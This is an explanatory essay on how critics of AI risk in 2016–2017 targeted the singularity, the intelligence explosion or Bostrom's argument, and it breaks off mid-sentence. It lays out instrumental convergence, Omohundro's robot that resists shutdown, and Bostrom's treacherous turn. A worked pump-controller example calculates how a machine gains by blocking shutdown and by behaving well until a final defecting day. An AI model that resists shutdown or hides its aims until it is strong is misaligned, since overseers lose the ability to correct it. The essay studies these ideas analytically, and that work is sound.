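# Which version of AI risk the intelligence explosion critics of 2016–2017 were attacking

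## Who was arguing with whom, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive work. He argued that such a machine, a superintelligence, could be a catastrophe for humanity, and that work to prevent this should start long before anyone can build one. Over the next three years a number of technologists and AI researchers argued in public that the fear was mistaken.

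Critics could have meant any of several fears about AI. Some people expected a "singularity", a moment, often with a predicted date, when technology escapes its makers' control. Films had long shown machines that hate people, or that become conscious and rebel. Bostrom worried that a very capable machine might pursue a goal its makers had specified badly, which it could do without hatred or consciousness. A good objection to the singularity may not address Bostrom's worry, and people who shared that worry complained that critics kept making such objections. The critics complained in turn that the worry was too vague to test.

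Here, a *proponent* is someone who holds that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, not someone who advocates building AI. A *skeptic* or *critic* is someone who publicly disputed that risk or the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself.

### From the book to the headlines

*Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller, and BioEdge, a bioethics news site, noted endorsements from Elon Musk of Tesla and from Bill Gates. Famous people then brought a shortened version of its argument to a much larger public. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) quoted Musk's remark that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Floridi also described what Musk feared as "Terminator-like", which was his own wording, not Musk's.

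Headlines simplified the dispute further. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, opened a 2016 article, reprinted in Woord's *The Era of AI*, with two examples. *Newsweek* warned that AI "Could Wipe Us Out", and *The Guardian* used Bostrom's simile comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb. Etzioni traced such headlines through Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking back to Bostrom. Other outlets set the celebrities against the experts. The blogger Scott Alexander collected several such pieces in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, including *Popular Science*'s "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better".

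So a critic writing in 2016 might have been answering the book, Musk, or the newspaper, and their claims were not all the same.

### The Edge.org discussion of 2014

The dispute over who had understood whom began before any of the 2016 texts. On 14 November 2014, the website Edge.org published a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). A CNBC story about Musk and Hawking had prompted the talk, in which Lanier names both men but not Bostrom. In his introduction, John Brockman of Edge named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as part of the background and invited comments of up to 500 words, which could go beyond Lanier's piece. The page lists eighteen commenters, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Lee Smolin. Three other commenters, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the computer scientist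 Stuart Russell, appear again later in this report.

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the risk, answered them that month. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* took up one passage each from Smolin, Pinker and Kelly. Smolin had written that those who worry seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing hardware. Pinker had accused "AI dystopias" of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Kelly had asked why a program would take the supposedly selfish step of making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser replied that none of this was the case MIRI or Bostrom's institute made, and guessed that some participants "probably haven't had time to read *Superintelligence* yet".

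Muehlhauser also allowed that some of the commenters might be answering arguments they had heard from other people. This is a large concession, because they had been asked to respond to a news story in 500 words, not to review a book. The reply shows that Smolin and Pinker described a fear that MIRI did not hold, but many other people may have held it.

A month later, Muehlhauser cut the list to two in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). He argued that the case for concern does not assume that human-level AI is coming soon or that progress is exponential, and that it does not assume a machine will "wake up" and want people dead. Proponents had therefore made their full complaint by the end of 2014, more than a year before Walsh's paper, the earliest of the critical texts below.

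### The texts of 2016 and 2017

In order of date, with the replies in their places:

- 20 February 2016: Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, posts six arguments against a runaway of machine intelligence, Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*.
- May 2016: the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Floridi (2016), calls true AI "utterly implausible" in the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence publishes a critical review of Bostrom's book.
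- 20 September 2016: Etzioni reports in *MIT Technology Review* a poll of AI researchers on when superintelligence will arrive, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises.
- 29 October 2016: the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gives a talk in Zagreb on "the idea that eats smart people", Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016).
- 2 November 2016: Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answer Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.
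- 13 January 2017: Matthew Graves answers Cegłowski point by point, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.
- 25 April 2017: Kelly disputes five assumptions behind a superhuman AI, Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*.
- September 2017: Brooks posts an essay on seven mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017), and *MIT Technology Review* runs a version on 6 October.
- November 2017: François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, publishes "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", later retitled and reposted as the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.
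- 6 December 2017: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answers Chollet, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Even the titles show that the critics had different targets. Walsh criticized the singularity and Chollet the intelligence explosion, while Cegłowski and Lawrence responded directly to Bostrom's book. Etzioni's title was about whether experts see a threat to humanity, but the poll asked only about dates.

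There were also smaller replies. Yampolskiy (2017) went through Walsh's six arguments and reached a similar conclusion, though he thought a singularity somewhat more likely than Walsh did. Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell beneath their article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

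### Four claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion, wherever one places the blame for it, comes from four terms that people used almost interchangeably.

The term *intelligence explosion* goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The term refers to this rapid feedback loop. The passage sets no date, but it does include the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage sometimes omit that condition. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, stops just before it, while Chollet, in the Lifeboat Foundation copy, quotes the whole sentence.

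*Singularity* is a wider and looser term. In the magazine version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh defines it as a tipping point at which self-improving machines set off "runaway technological growth", which is close to Good's idea. Others included much more in it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book is described in AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon*, attached dates to it, and told Kelly he was still comfortable with 2029 as the date for machines comparable to the human neocortex. Brooks adds that for some believers it includes uploading their minds and living forever. This report uses the word for the wide prediction that accelerating technology will transform human life, usually by a stated date. People can believe this and be optimistic about it. The 2017 guide to the skeptics *the fearless side of the great debate* counts Kurzweil among those who think the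 doomsday concerns are unfounded.

*Fast takeoff* is the claim that the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI will be too quick for people to correct their mistakes on the way. An intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could make it that quick. In MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, Graves roughly described the speed as self-improvement with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". In the survey by Müller and Bostrom that Alexander cites, AI researchers gave on average a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years. A researcher could give that answer and still reject a fast takeoff completely, because thirty years leaves a lot of time to notice that something is going wrong.

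*Imminence* is the claim that human-level AI is near. A fast takeoff is a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, whenever it begins. A person can believe in either without the other. For example, someone might expect human-level AI in 2150 and superintelligence a month later, while someone else might expect human-level AI in five years, followed by half a century of slow improvement.

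The proponents' own texts are also clearest on imminence. Bostrom wrote that a coming breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book", a line that Dafoe and Russell quoted against Etzioni. In the Edge reply, Muehlhauser cited a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and added that he and Bostrom would both put more weight on the later years. They wanted to start early because the safety problem, like climate change, might need several decades of work. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, an outside reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, likewise holds that no singularity is coming soon but that machines will almost certainly surpass people eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes.

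For these reasons, "it isn't coming soon" is a weak reply to Bostrom, though it is a good reply to Kurzweil and to anyone who took the *Newsweek* headline as a forecast.

### The two complaints

The proponents kept a record of their grievance. In August 2015 Muehlhauser posted a list of replies to critics and tagged each by topic, Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. Later additions brought in Graves on Cegłowski and Yudkowsky on Chollet. Nine of the replies are Muehlhauser's own, and most have more than one tag:

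| Tag | Replies (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Timelines | 6 |
| Malevolence confusion | 3 |
| Consciousness confusion | 2, one marked "Not sure" |
| Convergent instrumental goals | 2 |

Five more tags appear once each: "intelligence explosion", "anthropomorphic AI", "self-replication", "power requirements" and "glide scenario".

Muehlhauser, a proponent, chose the tags himself, so they show what he thought each dispute was about. They don't establish that the critic was wrong. The most common tag, "Timelines", doesn't imply a misunderstanding. The word "confusion" appears in five of the nine replies. Only two replies have the tag for convergent instrumental goals, the claim that machines with very different goals have the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. That claim is part of Bostrom's argument itself.

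Among the replies of 2016 and 2017, Dafoe and Russell put the complaint most sharply. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, they wrote that Etzioni was "not even addressing" the reason for the impact of Bostrom's book, and that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The two MIRI replies were milder. Graves praised Cegłowski for "laying out Bostrom's full argument", though with some minor points misstated. Yudkowsky called Chollet's essay "mostly on-point" and accepted its description of a self-improving "seed AI" as more or less what he had meant when he coined the term in 1998. He asked people to weigh the best arguments rather than the popular ones, but sympathised with annoyance at the popular version, saying that half of ride-share drivers respond "Oh, like Skynet!" when he tells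 them he works on AI.

The skeptics complained that believers in superintelligence were hard to argue with. When Brooks debated people who fear advanced AI, they regularly replied that he had not grasped its future power. "That is not an argument," Brooks wrote. He reasoned that nobody knows how to build such a machine, so nobody knows its limits, and its defenders can credit it with any power they need. Their claim is then "no longer falsifiable". Cegłowski called general intelligence "famously slippery", since it can mean skill at designing AI in one place and skill at modelling people in another. He said that believers in superintelligence "can argue you into the ground". Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that an expectation based on assumptions without evidence was closer to religious belief.

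This complaint also predates 2016. Lanier said on Edge in 2014 that talk of AI "adds a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. The proponents accepted part of the complaint. Graves denied that Bostrom uses one word in two senses, but granted that the best arguments rest on some vague terms and called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem".

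## The misaligned-optimizer argument and where an intelligence explosion enters it

The complaints of both sides are easier to judge with the argument itself written out. Proponents worded it in different ways, but their texts supply five premises:

1. People will build highly capable machines that pursue goals.
2. The goal in such a machine will not exactly match what people want.
3. More intelligence will not close the gap, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
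4. Whatever its final goal, the machine will have reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and gain resources, since these help with nearly any goal. This is instrumental convergence.
5. Such a machine could become powerful enough to defeat people's attempts to correct it.

If all five premises hold, a machine could do enormous harm while carrying out exactly the goal its makers gave it. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for whatever actions score highest on some goal, and it is *misaligned* if that goal differs from what people want. The premises don't require the machine to redesign itself, and they don't specify how quickly it becomes powerful. Bostrom's version of the argument and Russell's differ on how quickly that happens.

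### From Wiener's bottle factory to Russell's variables

The worry about goals is older than Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that if the rules for winning a war game didn't match what the country wanted, a machine trained on such games could win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener advised people to make certain that the goal they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

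Wiener limited this advice to cases where a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it finishes. Speed was therefore part of the argument from the start, but he meant how fast a machine acts compared with how fast its owner finds out. Over six months, a bottle factory can do more than an inattentive owner notices without becoming any more intelligent. Dafoe and Russell, in MIT Technology Review, credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960 and added that it remained unsolved.

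In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the reason a machine might resist correction. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", whatever the system's design. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 conference talk on the paper, is a robot whose goal is to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, so a robot able to foresee this would act to prevent it. It would also try to get more resources to help it play, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from other people.

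Self-improvement is a large part of the talk. Omohundro expected capable systems to rewrite their own software and remove inconsistencies in their preferences until they behaved like the rational agents of economic theory. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and a system that examines its own structure would have a reason to remove such a loop. But Omohundro gave no timetable for this, and his point about the off switch doesn't depend on self-improvement. In January 2016, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he made that point in a single sentence about chess that involves no self-improvement.

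Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, carefully worded the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system with a great deal of that skill could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, even if true wisdom does bring good values with it. Bostrom allowed that there might be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, but a machine could still be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

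The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom said in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects people. He thought a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

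Bostrom hedged instrumental convergence more heavily. He listed five widely useful subgoals: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. If rivals have already taken the available resources, a latecomer may gain nothing by trying to get them. Bostrom wrote that nobody yet fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents changes these incentives. Even a modest goal can be unsafe, though. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep checking its count, using more resources each time, if no other action scored higher.

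Russell put the argument in its shortest form in November 2014, in a comment on Lanier's Edge talk. He named two problems, both reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. The machine's goal may not match human values, and any sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources to achieve its task. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, added that a system optimising over n variables, when its goal depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad.

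### A river and a pump

Why would a machine push a variable that its goal ignores? A small invented example makes the mechanism visible.

A controller runs a pump that draws water from a river for a factory. It can draw w units, from 0 to 100, and its goal is to maximise the factory's output, which is 10√w. People downstream need water too. They start to suffer once the pump takes more than 40 units, and each further unit does 5 units of damage. The true value of the arrangement, counting everyone, is therefore:

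- 10√w, when w is 40 or less
- 10√w − 5(w − 40), when w is more than 40

Nobody put the damage into the controller's goal.

| Water drawn (w) | Output, which the controller maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| 40 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 100 | −200 |

Suppose the factory's first pump is weak and can draw only 20 units. The controller runs it at full capacity, and output and true value are both 44.7. The controller's goal is already wrong, but no test on this pump could reveal it, because output and true value are identical up to 40 units. Then the factory installs a stronger pump. Output still rises with every unit, so the controller draws all 100. Output reaches 100 and true value falls to −200, whereas stopping at 40 units would have given people 63.2.

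The controller had the same goal throughout. Someone bought a bigger pump, but the controller did not improve itself, and it had no consciousness or malice towards the people downstream.

The variable missing from the goal is the water left in the river, 100 − w. The controller drives it to zero because the factory could use every unit left there. The harm depends on this competition for a shared resource. If the factory's output had peaked at w = 30, the controller would have stopped there and done no harm, which is why Russell needed the word "often". According to the instrumental convergence argument, such competition is common because energy, matter and computing power are useful for nearly every goal, so a powerful optimizer of nearly anything would compete with people for them.

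So far, an operator could simply switch the pump off. But if the controller plans ten days ahead, it has to account for the output a shutdown would lose. Drawing 100 units a day gives a total of 1,000, or only 100 if the operators shut the pump down after the first day. Blocking the shutdown is therefore worth up to 900 units, although nobody gave the controller a goal of survival. The controller can't block it if all it can do is open and close a valve, but it might if it can also write emails and move money. The arithmetic shows an incentive to resist shutdown, but not whether a machine would ever be able to.

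### What a fast takeoff adds

If the draw w rises gradually from 40 units to 50, true value drops from 63.2 to 20.7. That is a serious loss, but true value stays above zero until w is about 54.8, and an operator who notices the drop can turn the pump down. A jump from 20 to 100 gives the operator no such chance, because the last reading before the disaster is normal.

Slowness helps only if people are watching the right variable. As w rises slowly from 40 to 50, output rises from 63.2 to 70.7, so a manager who looks only at output will be pleased.

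A fast takeoff would be a jump of this kind in the abilities of AI. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes his three takeoff speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) pointed out that Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff. But according to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which defends Bostrom, he expected an intelligence explosion to produce superintelligence soon after the first general AI. Three parts of his case depend on that expectation to different degrees.

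The part of the argument that relies most on an intelligence explosion is the *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one system or group to dominate all others. Bostrom argued that a single AI project might get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. If takeoff lasts a week, a laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival will have a superintelligence months before the rival's takeoff begins. The same lead is small if takeoff lasts thirty years, and rivals and governments have time to resist. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted that any one project could get so far ahead. He saw intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules, with no single place to improve it. One project could still become dominant slowly, since early leads sometimes compound, but Bostrom would need a separate argument for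 that.

Another claim is that people will not get to learn by trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail in small ways and fixing what broke. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper, says that in an explosion there would by default be no time for "slow trial and error". If the same transition took fifty years, many failures should come early, while they do little damage.

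Bostrom had a reply to this. In his story, people have decades of experience and learn the wrong lesson from it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a driverless truck that crashes and a military drone that fires at civilians. Engineers respond with smarter systems, accidents fall, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and let it out.

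This leads to the *treacherous turn*, in which a weak AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to get its way. The AI may have been concealing its aims, but Bostrom also described a turn that needs no prior deceit. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The pump limited to 20 units also behaved well without deceit.

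A treacherous turn can happen without a fast takeoff. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains it by a threshold of capability: below it an agent does better by cooperating, and above it the agent can take what it wants by force. Even the river controller has a version of this, though it never becomes smarter or faster. Suppose the operators will shut it down at the end of any day on which it draws more than 40 units. Drawing 100 on the first day gives a ten-day total of 100, while drawing 40 every day gives 632. The best plan is to draw 40 for nine days and 100 on the tenth, when a shutdown can no longer reduce the total, which comes to 669.

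Takeoff speed affects whether people would survive the first treacherous turn. In a slow transition, many moderately capable systems would reach the point of turning at different times. Some would presumably misjudge the moment and fail in public, and operators would learn what to look for. Bostrom's argument requires an early attempt to succeed outright, which is much more likely if one system goes from harmless to unstoppable before anyone has seen a failed attempt.

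Russell's version has no step like these. In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he criticized what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. He thought the problem was already visible in social-media algorithms that learn to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. His argument for a catastrophe does require machines with superhuman abilities acting on a global scale, and his answer to "we can always just switch it off" assumes a superintelligent machine that has already thought of the switch. But his reasoning would be the same if machines took fifty years to reach that level.

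A slow arrival is a difficulty for Russell because it gives people time to correct the objective, so he needs some reason to think they won't. Part of his answer is that preparation may take a long time, which is why nobody who detected an asteroid due in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. The other part is that, in his view, AI researchers were putting their effort into denying the problem. These claims are about how hard the repair is and how people behave, so a critic can dispute them without mentioning self-improving machines.

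Proponents therefore had at least two arguments for the risk, and refuting the intelligence explosion would damage Bostrom's more than Russell's. An argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes the explosion in the book's central thesis, that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion. Without an explosion, Bostrom loses the quickest route to a single dominant machine and much of the reason to think humanity gets only one try. Brundage thought the book would still be useful for designing less powerful systems, but that is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's. Russell's argument would lose some urgency but keep all its premises. So proponents can't dismiss an attack on the explosion as a misunderstanding of Bostrom, though it is a poor answer to Russell. Some later proponents also relied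 less on speed. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined the standard case with rapid destruction and a gradual loss of control as alternatives, either of which would be enough.

### The weak points of the five premises

Grace wrote that outline to look for holes in it, and her list includes most of the best objections to the premises. These objections apply at any speed of takeoff.

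Useful machines may not need to be optimizers in the dangerous sense. Grace imagined a house-tidying machine built from a huge number of if-then rules, which would reliably tidy the house without searching for strange new ways to do it. If machines that maximise a goal are as hard to handle as proponents believe, buyers have a reason to prefer one like Grace's.

A small mismatch in goals may also do only a little harm. Suppose the river controller learned from examples that damage downstream starts at 42 units, when it actually starts at 40. It would choose w = 42, which has a true value of 54.8, compared with the best possible value of 63.2. Grace drew a comparison with computer-generated faces. Someone drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but systems that have learned from many photographs almost never do. Proponents of the argument have to show that the error will be large,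 or that it will affect something where small errors are ruinous.

Brooks rejected the orthogonality thesis outright, but a critic can accept it without weakening their case much. The possibility of a brilliant machine with a terrible goal doesn't show how often the methods engineers actually use will produce one.

Instrumental convergence depends on goals that extend well into the future. Grace gave the example of a chess player in a timed game: someone who mainly wants to win that game has no reason to use up minutes gathering resources for better chess. Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because its goal covers all the games it might ever play. Similarly, the river controller has a reason to avoid being shut down tomorrow only if its goal includes tomorrow's output.

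Human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and much less from individual brilliance, so a machine somewhat smarter than any person would still be far weaker than a society. Grace wrote that a Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American can get drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptional mathematician. This objection is strongest against a single machine that suddenly outruns everyone, and weaker against a large population of machines, because Grace guessed that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with one another.

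## The singularity and the intelligence explosion as targets

Someone who writes that the singularity isn't coming may be denying that superhuman AI is near, that technological progress follows an exponential law, or that AI will improve itself explosively. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Shortly before Walsh's paper appeared, Eden (2016) similarly divided the singularity into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*. He thought people should first ask which singularity they were arguing about.

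Kurzweil and Bostrom differ on all three claims. MIRI set out the contrast in its essay on Brooks and the philosopher John Searle:

| | Kurzweil | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Around 2029 | No date; even a 10% chance that it takes until after 2075, or after 2100, seemed to him too low |
| From there to far superhuman AI | The mid-2040s, after an "era of consolidation" | Soon afterwards |
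| Main reason | Exponential trends like Moore's law | AI takes over the work of improving AI |

Kurzweil expects human-level machines to arrive early and then take about fifteen years to transform everything. Bostrom thinks they may arrive late but become far more capable soon afterward. A critic who shows that self-improvement is slow therefore weakens Bostrom's argument much more than Kurzweil's, which already allows for a slow stretch.

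### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni's evidence concerned how soon superintelligence would arrive. In March 2016, according to AI Impacts, the professional association AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant work in AI. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

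| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he could add the last two rows together. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* then reported that 92% of the experts put superintelligence beyond the horizon. The subtitle of his article made the stronger claim that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

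The third row has no upper limit, so placing someone in it doesn't show whether they were worried. One fellow who chose it wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Russell chose it too. Walsh would also have belonged there, since he expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. Even Kurzweil's usual date for the singularity, 2045, was far enough away to fit, at 29 years.

In MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of misconstruing Russell's own answer. They also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The two surveys agreed on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of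 human-level AI, so one would expect most of Etzioni's to say that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could equally have run the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That is also a stretch, because someone who picks a date range isn't calling the event inevitable, but it shows that the same numbers could be given very different headlines.

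Their main objection was that none of this applied to Bostrom, who had written that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument". They compared AI risk to climate change, which people take seriously although its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One mistake doesn't show that experts are usually wrong, but it gives the 25% who answered "never" a reason to be less certain.

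Etzioni's response was friendly. Besides his apology and his concession about the media, he wrote that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, which he called the key point of his article. He acknowledged remaining differences over "the intricacies of the arguments" and left them to be resolved over time. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat".

Etzioni may not have needed that step. In remarks to Inverse, he called dangerous AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but objected to treating it as urgent. The forum post *new article from oren etzioni* summarises a later article in which he listed signs that would suggest human-level AI is getting close, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and systems that formulate their own learning problems. On this view, people can wait for such signs to appear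 before they worry.

This is a better argument than the survey, and it does engage with Bostrom. But it works only if people have enough time to do the safety work between the canary's death and the arrival of the dangerous machine. It therefore depends on a slow takeoff or an easy safety problem, and a question about dates can't provide evidence for either.

### Floridi's Singularitarians

In his spring 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, Floridi described believers in superintelligence as a church with three dogmas: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that the present generation has a duty to prevent it or make it benign.

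He then criticized the mathematics of Moore's law with a joke from *The Economist*. Farmed turkeys weighed 13.2 pounds on average in 1929 and now weigh over 30. At that rate, they would be as big as people in 150 years and far bigger than the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential at first can flatten into an S-curve.

Floridi's Singularitarian combines Kurzweil's reliance on Moore's law with Bostrom's belief in a danger and a duty to address it. Neither man holds this combination of views, since Kurzweil is an optimist and Bostrom didn't base his conclusion on Moore's law. Floridi named Gates, Hawking and Musk as the prominent converts. A year later, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he tied Singularitarianism to Good's intelligence explosion instead of Moore's law, which brought it closer to Bostrom's position.

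At least one writer held something close to the composite position. When Floridi repeated the attack in a newspaper column, The Next Web (2016) ran a reply that cited "the unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" and called the danger common sense, and Floridi had a good answer to that writer.

Floridi and Bostrom even agreed about the habits of forecasters. Floridi mocked Singularitarians for choosing dates near enough to cause worry but too far off for anyone to check in their lifetimes. Bostrom, in a passage that MIRI quotes, called two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" and observed that twenty years may also be about the time left in a forecaster's career.

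Floridi considered the argument without any dates. He granted that if a superintelligence appeared, "we would be in deep trouble", but said the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He therefore accepted the conditional claim. His whole case rests on the machine being "utterly implausible", which he believed because nobody had any idea how to begin building one.

The AI forecasting researcher Kaj Sotala had already objected to this kind of inference, in a comment to Brooks rather than to Floridi. Brooks had cited a paper by Sotala and Stuart Armstrong on 95 past predictions of human-level AI, which found experts no more reliable than anyone else. He concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, and then told everyone to relax because it was far away. MIRI reports that Sotala found this curious, because if nobody knows, people "shouldn't be too confident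 in our predictions in either direction".

The point also applies to Floridi, since not knowing how to build something is a poor reason to be sure that nobody will. This doesn't mean anyone has to worry, because the Horsemen of the Apocalypse have no known arrival date either. But the two cases differ because people weren't spending billions of dollars trying to bring about the Horsemen, as they were with AI.

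### Walsh's six objections

Walsh had a more precise target, a runaway in machine intelligence. He mentioned Kurzweil's date of 2045, but he also quoted Bostrom's 2002 claim that human-level AI "leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence". The quotation represents Bostrom's view fairly, and most of Walsh's objections address it. Walsh said explicitly that he was not predicting that AI would fall short of superhuman ability.

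Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered each objection:

| Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|
| Speed isn't intelligence: a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess | Nobody has trained a dog for thousands of years, so this is speculation |
| Human intelligence is no special tipping point | It may be special, because a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can |
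| Skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself | A superintelligence would, by definition, also be better at AI research |
| Returns diminish | Some sums of shrinking terms still grow without limit |
| The universe sets limits to intelligence | They may be too far away to matter |
| Some problems are beyond any computer | A machine can be superintelligent without solving those |

The reply about the dog is weak. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better one, that a machine might form more powerful mental representations than people do, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. Yampolskiy considered the objection about self-improvement probably the strongest of the six. Walsh's example for that objection was deep learning, which had made computers far better at recognising speech and images. These gains had not improved the learning algorithms,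 which people still had to redesign by hand.

To illustrate diminishing returns, Walsh imagined a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. Its intelligence goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and never reaches 2. Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose total has no upper limit. That total grows very slowly, first passing 10 at the 12,367th term, so a machine that improved this way would have no limit on its intelligence but wouldn't undergo an intelligence explosion.

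What matters is how strongly a machine's present ability raises the speed of its next improvement. Write I for its intelligence and t for time, and suppose it starts at I = 2:

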